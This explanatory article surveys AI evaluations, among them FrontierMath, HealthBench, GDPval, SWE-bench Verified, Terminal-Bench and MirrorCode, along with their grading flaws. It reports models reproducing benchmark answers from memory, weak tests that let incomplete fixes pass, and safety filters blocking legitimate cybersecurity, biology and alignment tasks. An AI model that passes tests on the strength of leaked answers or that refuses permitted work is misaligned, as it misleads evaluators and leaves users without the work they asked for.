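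Re-examining only the disagreements can raise a score but never lower it. The risk of an inflated score is small here, because a model is very unlikely to match an expert's wrong decimal by chance, though it could if both relied on the same faulty source. Some experts also used AI to help solve their own problems, so the answer key was not always independent of the models, and some answers may have leaked.

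The agents also took the test without access to the web. Astra then solved 46 problems, only three fewer than with access, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. Since the final answers were unpublished, the models also had to choose the right formulas, adapt them to a new case and calculate correctly.

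This is a large advance in under two years. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) tested models including o1 and o3-mini on 57 new problems, from undergraduate to research level, and found the research-level problems "mostly unsolved".

Before physicists can solve a well-defined calculation, someone has to ask a good question and turn it into one. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler, related problem when the original proves too hard. They have not measured this, and they accept that other physicists' experiences may differ.

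### Problems that nobody has solved

FrontierMath is the best-known attempt to test AI models on research-level mathematics. Epoch AI commissioned original problems from mathematicians and released the first results in late 2024. The answers are large numbers or other exact objects that are hard to guess and that a program can check. The problems come in four tiers of difficulty, and a problem in the hardest tier might take a specialist days or weeks.

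OpenAI paid for most of the problems. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on the test, and later admitted it should have been more open with the mathematicians who contributed. OpenAI can see most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch AI said the company had agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI withholds some solutions, including those to 20 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier, to check whether OpenAI's models do worse on those problems.

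Because of this arrangement, how much weight to give GPT-6 Astra's 98% on that tier depends on which problems the figure covers. If it covers all of them, Astra missed only about one, so it must have solved nearly all of the held-back problems, and OpenAI's access can't explain the result. If it covers only the problems OpenAI can see, readers have to rely on the company's promise.

In early 2026, Epoch AI also added to FrontierMath a set of open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Answers can still be graded because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. One problem asked for a polynomial whose solutions have a particular kind of symmetry, known as the Mathieu group M23. Nobody had found such a polynomial, but a computer can test whether a proposed one has the right symmetry.

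Most open questions in mathematics require a proof, and human referees may spend months on a long proof and still overlook a gap. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author, human or machine, writes out the definitions, the statement of the theorem and every step of the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, and rejects any step that does not, however obvious it may look to a person.

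Chandra and colleagues list one such result, the "dying percolation conjecture", among the important open problems that AI agents have solved. The conjecture concerns an endless grid of pipes, each open with probability *p* and otherwise blocked. If *p* is low, water that enters at one point reaches only a limited region. Above a critical value, *p*<sub>c</sub>, the water has some chance of spreading for ever. The conjecture is that this chance is zero at exactly *p*<sub>c</sub>. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions and in eleven or more, but not in between, which includes three-dimensional space. The Lean proof covers every dimension from two upwards.

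To trust this result, a mathematician needs to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, and to confirm that the proof contains no extra axioms or placeholders for missing steps, which Lean can list automatically. The main remaining danger is a bad definition. If the definition of an endless flow had made such a flow impossible, the theorem would be true but worthless.

A checked proof of an open problem is strong evidence that a model, perhaps with human help, can produce original mathematics, but weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. A benchmark score reflects failures as well as successes, whereas nobody outside the company running the model knows how many other open problems its agents tried and failed to solve.

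### Correct, new, and the model's own work

A proof checker can establish that a result is correct, but not that it is new or that the model did the work. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof, which about 10,000 agents found in 88 hours, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. It led to a dispute of the kind that a proof checker cannot settle.

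Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, because checking it doesn't depend on where the method came from.

Chandra and colleagues mention mathematical results that agents found for people with no formal expertise in mathematics, who are unlikely to have supplied the decisive idea. When experts direct the agents, the human contribution is much harder to separate from the model's.

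In biology, even checking whether a result is correct may take a long time. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Other researchers can confirm that the DNA sequences exist, but they need laboratory experiments to find out what the enzymes do, which was still unknown as of early October.

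The finding may not have been new either. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calls it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If so, the two groups may have reached the same result independently, which would make the finding more credible but weaken Anthropic's claim to have been first.

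Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company suggested. This is plausible, because much of the skill in such a search is deciding what kind of enzyme to look for and which of thousands of candidates deserve attention. If Anthropic's biologists made those decisions, the discovery was largely theirs, though the agents saved them a great deal of labour. If the agents made them, Claude did something close to independent research. To tell which, outsiders would need all the instructions people gave the agents, including any added partway through, and a record of who chose the final candidate.

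## Medicine, law and finance: work judged by experts

Most professional work has no answer key. Two good lawyers will write different memos from the same file, and a bad memo can still get most of the facts right. Testers mainly grade such work either by awarding points for each thing it should contain or by asking an expert to choose between two pieces without knowing who produced them.

### Points for each criterion

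Each criterion in a rubric is worth a number of points, which is negative for harmful content. The score is the number of points earned divided by the number a perfect answer would earn. In an invented case, a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks two models what he can take for a sore back, and both answer.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests paracetamol first | +10 | 10 | 10 |
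| Gives a safe maximum dose | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lists symptoms that need a doctor | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| Suggests heat and gentle movement | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Uses plain words | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Asks about his other medicines | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends a drug that is dangerous with warfarin | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Total out of 40 | | 26 | 26 |

Both answers score 65%. Answer B only lacks a little detail, but Answer A tells the man to try ibuprofen if paracetamol doesn't help, which could cause serious bleeding. If the author of the rubric had not thought of the last criterion, Answer A would have scored 90%.

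One remedy is to give credit only for work that meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* applies this rule to GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks that require answers from long professional documents. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the best score, 35%, on the leaderboard of Surge AI, the data company behind the test. The rule is harsh, because Answer B would also fail even though the man could safely follow it.

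A gate is more selective, because only certain faults reduce the score to zero. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses gates for many of its tasks. If a model writes instructions for a cutting machine that would make the tool collide with something, the model scores zero, however accurate the finished part would have been. With a gate on dangerous drugs, Answer A would score zero and Answer B would keep its 65%.

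### Choosing the better of two

In a blind comparison, an expert sees a task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional. The expert picks the better one or calls a tie. Because the expert judges the work as a whole, they can catch faults that the writers of a rubric didn't anticipate.

The best-known example is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task comes from something the professional produced at work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. The median task takes an expert about four hours, and a few take weeks.

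OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used them for the comparisons. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. The average comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took about as many hours as one person works in a year.

The win rate of OpenAI's models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated at least as good as the professional's. Win rates can be counted with or without ties, and Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard offers both. Counting ties can move a model past 50%. A model with 40 wins and 15 ties in 100 comparisons scores 40% on wins alone and 55% with ties included.

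A win rate also doesn't show how serious the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Catastrophic failures occurred in under 2% of all tasks, too few to affect the win rate much, but they might be the main concern for a hospital or a bank.

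Appearance also affected the experts' judgments. They liked Claude's formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its files for visual faults and avoid padding, its win rate rose by five points. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

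Artificial Analysis has since used GDPval tasks to rank models on the Elo scale used in chess. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1890 points, and GPT-5.5 had 1769. By the usual Elo formula, Opus would win about two thirds of comparisons between them. The ranking does not measure how often either model would beat a professional, so it cannot extend the series that ended with GPT-5.

### Medicine after the licensing exam

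For years, developers showed their models' progress in medicine with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a model from OpenEvidence, a company that makes AI for doctors, got every question right. No later model can score higher. Unlike patients, exam questions also supply the relevant facts and a list of possible answers.

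OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test models on tasks closer to medical practice. It has 5,000 realistic conversations, and the model has to write the next reply in each. A group of 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria such as including necessary facts and avoiding jargon (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

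Scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning, according to OpenAI. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, GPT-4o scored zero and GPT-5 scored 46.2%. However, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case scores were about a third lower than the averages, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

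By late 2026 HealthBench had lost much of its value for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that evaluates medical AI, ran eight models on eight shortlisted tests. It dropped three tests of medical knowledge because they were saturated, and HealthBench because its scores did not separate the models well enough.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, covers work that clinicians do themselves. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists the three areas as consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. The test has 525 cases, and in about a third of them physicians were trying to make a model fail. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also had physicians who specialized in the relevant field answer every case, with web access and no time limit. GPT-5.4,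 running in ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored higher than the physicians.

OpenAI had an interest in that result. It designed the test, used GPT-5.4 as the grader, and published the comparison when it launched the product. Independent runs are therefore more useful for comparing companies. These are some of *InclusionMed*'s November 2026 scores on HealthBench Professional, grouped by the skill each task requires.

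| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 57.5 | 36.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |

All ten of the project's leading models did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. A patient could easily mistake good communication for good clinical judgment. Kimi K3.1 Pro communicated better than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored 22 points lower on safety and ethics.

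Models score lower when grading is stricter. *InclusionMed* also reports results on PhysicianBench, in which an agent works in a mock system of patient records and passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. Ten models failed 912 of about 6,700 checkpoints, or 14%. If these failures were spread randomly, only about 38% of cases would have none, because each case has nearly seven checkpoints. On CHI-Bench, a similar test of American healthcare administration, including insurance approvals, no model completed more than 25.3% of cases.

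### How far doctors agree

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a rubric criterion, so rubric scores are less exact than they look. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgements. In 22.5% of cases, physicians judging the same answer on the same criterion did not all agree. They were most likely to disagree about middling answers.

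Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so strict or lenient marking was not the main cause of disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Test writers could therefore improve agreement somewhat by describing cases more fully, but most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

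*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, shows how disagreement between physicians affects scores. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, and their scores for the same case differed by an average of 23.5 points out of 100. A score on a single case therefore means little. Averages over hundreds of cases are steadier because harsh and generous marks tend to offset each other.

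Averaging does not correct faults in the rubric itself. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's criteria are weighted by judgement, without a formal link to medical evidence. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, found a more practical problem. They took answers by OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, and graded both versions with the same rubric.

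Adding an error to an answer often did not change its score on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical test. In one example, a safe answer and a copy with a hundredfold overdose got indistinguishable scores. Clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The experiment shows that a high rubric score is poor evidence that an answer has no such errors, because a rubric mostly catches the mistakes its author expected. It did not measure how often models make these errors unprompted.

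Rubrics may also treat doctors unfairly, because a doctor who writes only what the patient needs will miss many items on a long list of criteria. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians at leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 cases, and other physicians marked each answer against 30 criteria. The doctors met 34% of the criteria, while 11 models met between 40% and 52% on the full benchmark. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that models can outscore doctors, but most of the doctors involved were still in specialist training, and a model marked the models' answers.

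Zheng and colleagues propose a score that gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than ten criteria, roughly the doctors' average. Each criterion from the tenth onwards earns an equal share of the marks. This lowers the models' scores to between 18% and 33%. Most of the fall comes from the change of scale, not from inadequate answers. An answer that meets 15 criteria scores 50% by the ordinary method and 29% by the new one, even though it beats the doctors' average.

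Outside these benchmarks, a model can also perform better on average and still make dangerous errors. Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reports a *Nature* study in which Google's health agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which general models such as Claude and Gemini beat dedicated medical tools, so a clinic should not assume that a product is better because it is made for medicine.

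### Law and finance

Lawyers and bankers usually work from a large set of documents, so newer tests give an agent the whole set. *APEX-Agents* (2026) contains 33 simulated projects with files and software. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks for these projects, 160 for each profession. Experienced professionals estimated that a task would take them an hour or two. All the tasks are public.

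According to *ShellBench* (2026), a survey and test of everyday agents, APEX-Agents uses a model to grade work against rubrics and reports how often an agent succeeds in all eight of eight attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would succeed in all eight only about 17% of the time. This measure suits work in which a client expects every contract to be right.

Gemini 4 Argon scored about 69% on the Vals Index in October. The index can help a buyer narrow the choice of models, but a law firm also needs the score on legal tasks alone, because a strong result in one field can make up for a weak one in another in the overall score.

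Similar work looks much harder on other tests. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 earned about 50% to 55% of the marks in business and law in June. Kan and colleagues call the legal and financial tasks in GDPx, their own benchmark, extremely difficult. They normally mark each task right or wrong, but also publish a ranking with partial credit because right-or-wrong marking shows too little of the difference between models.

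These percentages are consistent with each other. A model might find the relevant clauses in a contract and summarise most of them correctly, but miss the one that lets the other side cancel. Its summary would earn most of the marks under a rubric with partial credit and none under all-or-nothing marking. The summary might still save time for a law firm partner who has to check every line anyway, but not for a client who planned to rely on it.

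GDPval covers lawyers, accountants and financial managers too, but it leaves out tasks that need confidential personal information, proprietary software or conversations with other people. Its instructions also contain the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed to know. Finding out what a client wants is a large part of a lawyer's job, so scores on tasks with complete instructions probably overstate how well models would do in practice.

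### Which professions to test

A test of professional work can't cover most professions, and the three broadest tests use different criteria to select them. GDPval starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mostly on a computer.

Each occupation has about the same number of tasks, so this method doesn't weight the results by economic value, although it sounds as if it does. Concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year, count about as much as registered nurses, who earn $323 billion. A rise in the overall win rate could therefore come mainly from small occupations.

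*Agents' Last Exam* is designed for breadth instead. Sun and colleagues grouped the occupations in the US government's classification into 55 fields and excluded those whose core work is not digital. More than 250 experts supplied projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. Engineers turned the projects into tasks that a computer can run and score, and other experts reviewed them. By June 2026 there were 1,490 tasks, of which 150 were public, 1,017 were private, and the rest were awaiting review.

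The best system in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its Codex harness, fully completed 24% of the public tasks. On the easiest tier, it earned 64.7% of the marks but completed only 38.1% of the tasks, so a score of about 65%, like that of the invented medical answers, often meant unfinished work. It completed no tasks on the hardest tier. Sun and colleagues also studied the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and traced about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, so it failed more often because it didn't know what a professional would do than because it couldn't operate the software.

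Kan and colleagues reject both approaches in favour of the fields where they expect AI to matter most, since many ordinary tasks cannot justify the price of a top model. GDPx therefore has 206 tasks from 14 specialised data suppliers in 11 fields:

- law, finance and quantitative trading
- biology and materials science
- chip design and hardware design
- software engineering and cybersecurity
- AI alignment and AI systems that improve themselves.

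When GDPx came out on 1 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with only 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9%. Astra's lead over Fable amounts to about six tasks. Some low scores reflect refusals, because safety filters sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that excludes those fields, and accept that a user could reasonably prefer either.

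The fields in GDPx make sense for comparing the strongest models, which would all do well on easier work. They are a poor basis for judging AI's effect on the economy, because choosing them already assumes where that effect will be. If models became much better at property management or public administration, GDPx would not show it. *Agents' Last Exam* could, and it is the better guide to how widely a model has improved. The Remote Labor Index partly avoids having to choose fields by using real freelance jobs.

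### When a model marks the work

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so most of these tests use a model as the grader. Evaluators usually check whether the model agrees with experts as often as the experts agree with each other.

For GDPval, OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. Neither figure is high. A grader that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%, because OpenAI counts a tie as half agreement with a win or a loss. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore still recommend human experts.

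On HealthBench, physicians marked criteria as "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always marked "met" would usually agree with them. Researchers therefore use balanced F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". Such a grader would score only about 0.43. GPT-4.1, the original grader, scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-31B on the same physician labels and reported a score of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians themselves.

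On this evidence, a model can grade in place of one more physician when scores are averaged over many answers. But Gemma graded more leniently than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular case, and the difference varied with the type of criterion, so no fixed correction would make their scores comparable. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under a single grader.

Graders may also favour models from their own family. OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed less well with experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. That pattern alone does not prove favouritism, since good work is also harder to tell apart from a professional's. HealthBench Professional raises the same concern because its original grader is an OpenAI model, and in *InclusionMed*'s results two OpenAI models take the top two places in four of the six skill categories. Those rankings may be accurate, but a second run with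 another company's grader would make them more convincing. When a grader and a tested model share a developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports the model's rank under a second grader.

Long answers have an advantage because they get more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so an answer of 5,000 characters loses about nine points. This discourages padding but also penalises long answers to questions that need them.

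Testers can also leave the grader less to decide. Sun and colleagues reject any task that a model could grade only by saying whether the result looks right. When a model must inspect a video or image, they ask it narrow yes-or-no questions and have a program add up the answers. Farrow and colleagues found that specific criteria narrowed the gap between weak and strong graders. When they removed the criteria that checked particular medical facts, the share of hard cases in which a correct and a false answer tied rose from 3.6% to 39%.

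Even a perfect grader cannot deduct points for an error that the rubric does not mention. Farrow and colleagues tried adding criteria for known types of error and checking answers against medical sources. Both methods caught some errors that the original rubrics had missed, but they also flagged unaltered answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since o3 wrote the unaltered answers and could have made mistakes, so a physician would still have to check the flags.

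## Software engineering: code judged by tests

Software is easier to grade than medicine or law because a computer can run it. Most large projects have automated tests, which are short programs that check whether the software does what it should, and a benchmark can use them to grade a model's code. A computer can usually run a project's tests in minutes, while an expert in GDPval needs over an hour to compare two pieces of work.

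Software also has a ready supply of real tasks. Open-source projects publish their code on sites such as GitHub, along with users' bug reports, the fixes, and the tests that came with each fix. Benchmark developers can take a bug that somebody has already fixed, restore the code to its earlier state, and ask a model to fix it.

### One repair, step by step

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. One of its tasks comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. A user had reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that ends a line of text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the test works:

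1. The harness gives the model the bug report and Django's code from before the repair. The model does not see the tests.
2. The model looks for the code that checks usernames. There it should find the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which allows letters, digits and a few symbols. The `$` should mark the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a final newline.
3. The model changes the code. The human programmer had replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.
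4. The harness runs two sets of tests. Those in one set fail on the old code and pass once the fault is gone, such as a test that enters a name with a final newline and expects Django to refuse it. Those in the other set passed before and must still pass, such as a test that ordinary names still work.
5. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

Any change that passes the tests counts as a correct repair, even if it differs from the human one, so the reliability of the result depends on how good the tests are.

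### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Many of the original tasks were unfair. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned, and others failed for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as the version of Python. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one, and kept 500. It published them in August 2024 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

Scores then rose quickly. Of the 95 tasks used in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) passed 30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) passed 63. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) By February 2026 the record on the full benchmark was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

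OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. For example, one test loads a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. For example, a mathematics task describes one bug, but its tests check fixes for three.

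The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model scoring 80.9% would have almost no room to improve. But Claude Fable 5 scored well above that limit in June 2026, with 93.9% according to CodingFleet's *AI Coding Progress Tracker* and 95.0% on a leaderboard described by Digital Applied (2026), where developers had reported 99 of the 100 scores themselves. At either score, Fable 5 passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have guessed some of the missing details from the project's conventions, but it may also have seen the answers.

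OpenAI found evidence that models had already seen answers. It used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks, and all three could reproduce parts of some tasks from memory. Given only the identifier of the username task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the repair, with the correct line numbers. A good model would hardly need to remember such an easy repair. GPT-5.2's recall on another task is more worrying. The tests for that task require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes while working on the task.

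These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores. OpenAI still concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the answers. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. The faults in the tests would have justified the decision even without the leaks. Epoch AI still lists the benchmark but labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

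### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI built it from longer tasks in four programming languages, and 731 of the tasks are public. Models improved even faster on it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. CodingFleet attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5.

The choice of harness can change which model leads. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran several models in one plain harness that offers only a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. The models' developers reported the opposite order, with GPT-5.4 at 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.4%. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness, it scored 54.7%, which closed more than half of the gap between CAIS's first figure and OpenAI's.

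OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under human supervision and judged 200 to be broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

A broken task can raise a score as well as lower it. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, at least 105 were. Some broken tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete repair passes, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

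Developers have largely stopped reporting SWE-bench Pro scores. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, noted in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had none.

### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench covers more kinds of work, including software, machine learning, science, security and hardware. The agent does every task by typing commands into a terminal, and each task has its own program to check the result. Stanford University and the Laude Institute led version 2.0, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025) reports that nearly 100 developers contributed.

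Terminal-Bench's organisers repair the benchmark continually. In May 2026, they announced version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The repairs raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 12.1%, with no change to the model. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 87.64% at an average cost of $0.50 per task, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

When version 3.0 was released with 74 harder tasks, Terminal-Bench reported a top score of 34.4%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks. According to Terminal-Bench, the organisers removed two tasks because the latest models always solved them, two because models refused to attempt them, two because solutions had become public, and two because of unresolved technical problems. They also repaired 19 tasks and raised the time limit to eight hours, so the best models now rarely run out of time.

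In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* put Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The best score had nearly doubled since version 3.0, partly because the models were better and partly because the conditions were fairer. An attempt can now be expensive. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8%, give or take 3.1 points, and the full run at about $4,700, or about $14 per attempt if each task ran five times.

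The leading models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 still fail about a third of the tasks, so a much better model could score clearly higher, although Kan and colleagues call the benchmark saturated. The leaders are hard to separate from each other, since Kimi is only two tasks ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The latest version, 4.1, has the same tasks with improved checking programs. An agent called Copilot Fusion leads Snorkel AI's leaderboard with 71.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are tied at 65.8%. Readers can use the version numbers to see which scores are comparable. Testers must rerun the models when the first number changes, but they can regrade existing work when only the second changes.

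### Rebuilding a whole program

Repairing a fault usually means changing a small part of a program. In METR's sample, the human repairs changed about 17 lines on average. To test agents on larger projects, Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, in which an agent has to recreate an entire program without seeing its code.

The agent can run the original program any number of times, read its documentation and try some example tests, but it has no internet access. Epoch AI then runs the new program on hundreds or thousands of test cases, about a third of which are hidden from the agent. The new program's output must match the original's exactly in every case. Because of the hidden cases, the agent can't pass by storing the right answers to the visible ones.

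The leaderboard covers 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages. These are usually Go, which is common, and Ada, which models have seen much less of because it is rare. An agent gets three attempts at each task, each limited to seven days and 10 billion tokens. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%. The top score is probably higher now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

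The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The estimate is rough, but even two weeks of an engineer's pay would far exceed $251. Epoch AI calls the task solved, although the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, short of the benchmark's own standard. Another run took 19 days and cost $2,600.

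The original programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorization and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they seemed to have memorized. Memorization therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

Meta's ProgramBench, released in May 2026, sets a similar challenge with 200 programs, but none of the nine models in Meta's study fully rebuilt any of them. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised set of 50 tasks, reports that agents on the original benchmark had six hours and a thousand steps, without the project's own tests to guide them. Some of the programs were also very large, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The shorter time limit and the lack of example tests probably explain much of the difference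 from MirrorCode, so neither result should be used alone to measure how large a program AI can write.

Rebuilding an existing program also leaves out a hard part of most projects, which is deciding what the software should do. Whenever a MirrorCode agent is unsure, it can run the original and copy the result. The 34 tasks in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* are more varied. They include rebuilding the version-control program git in another language, decoding speech from brain recordings and training a weather-forecasting model. Each task has a 20-hour limit, and agents can earn partial credit.

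### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A program that passes its tests behaves correctly in the cases the tests cover. It may still fail in other cases, and the code may be hard to read, break the project's conventions or include unnecessary changes. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, care about all of this because they will have to look after the code for years.

To measure the difference, METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for corrections, and gave their main reason.

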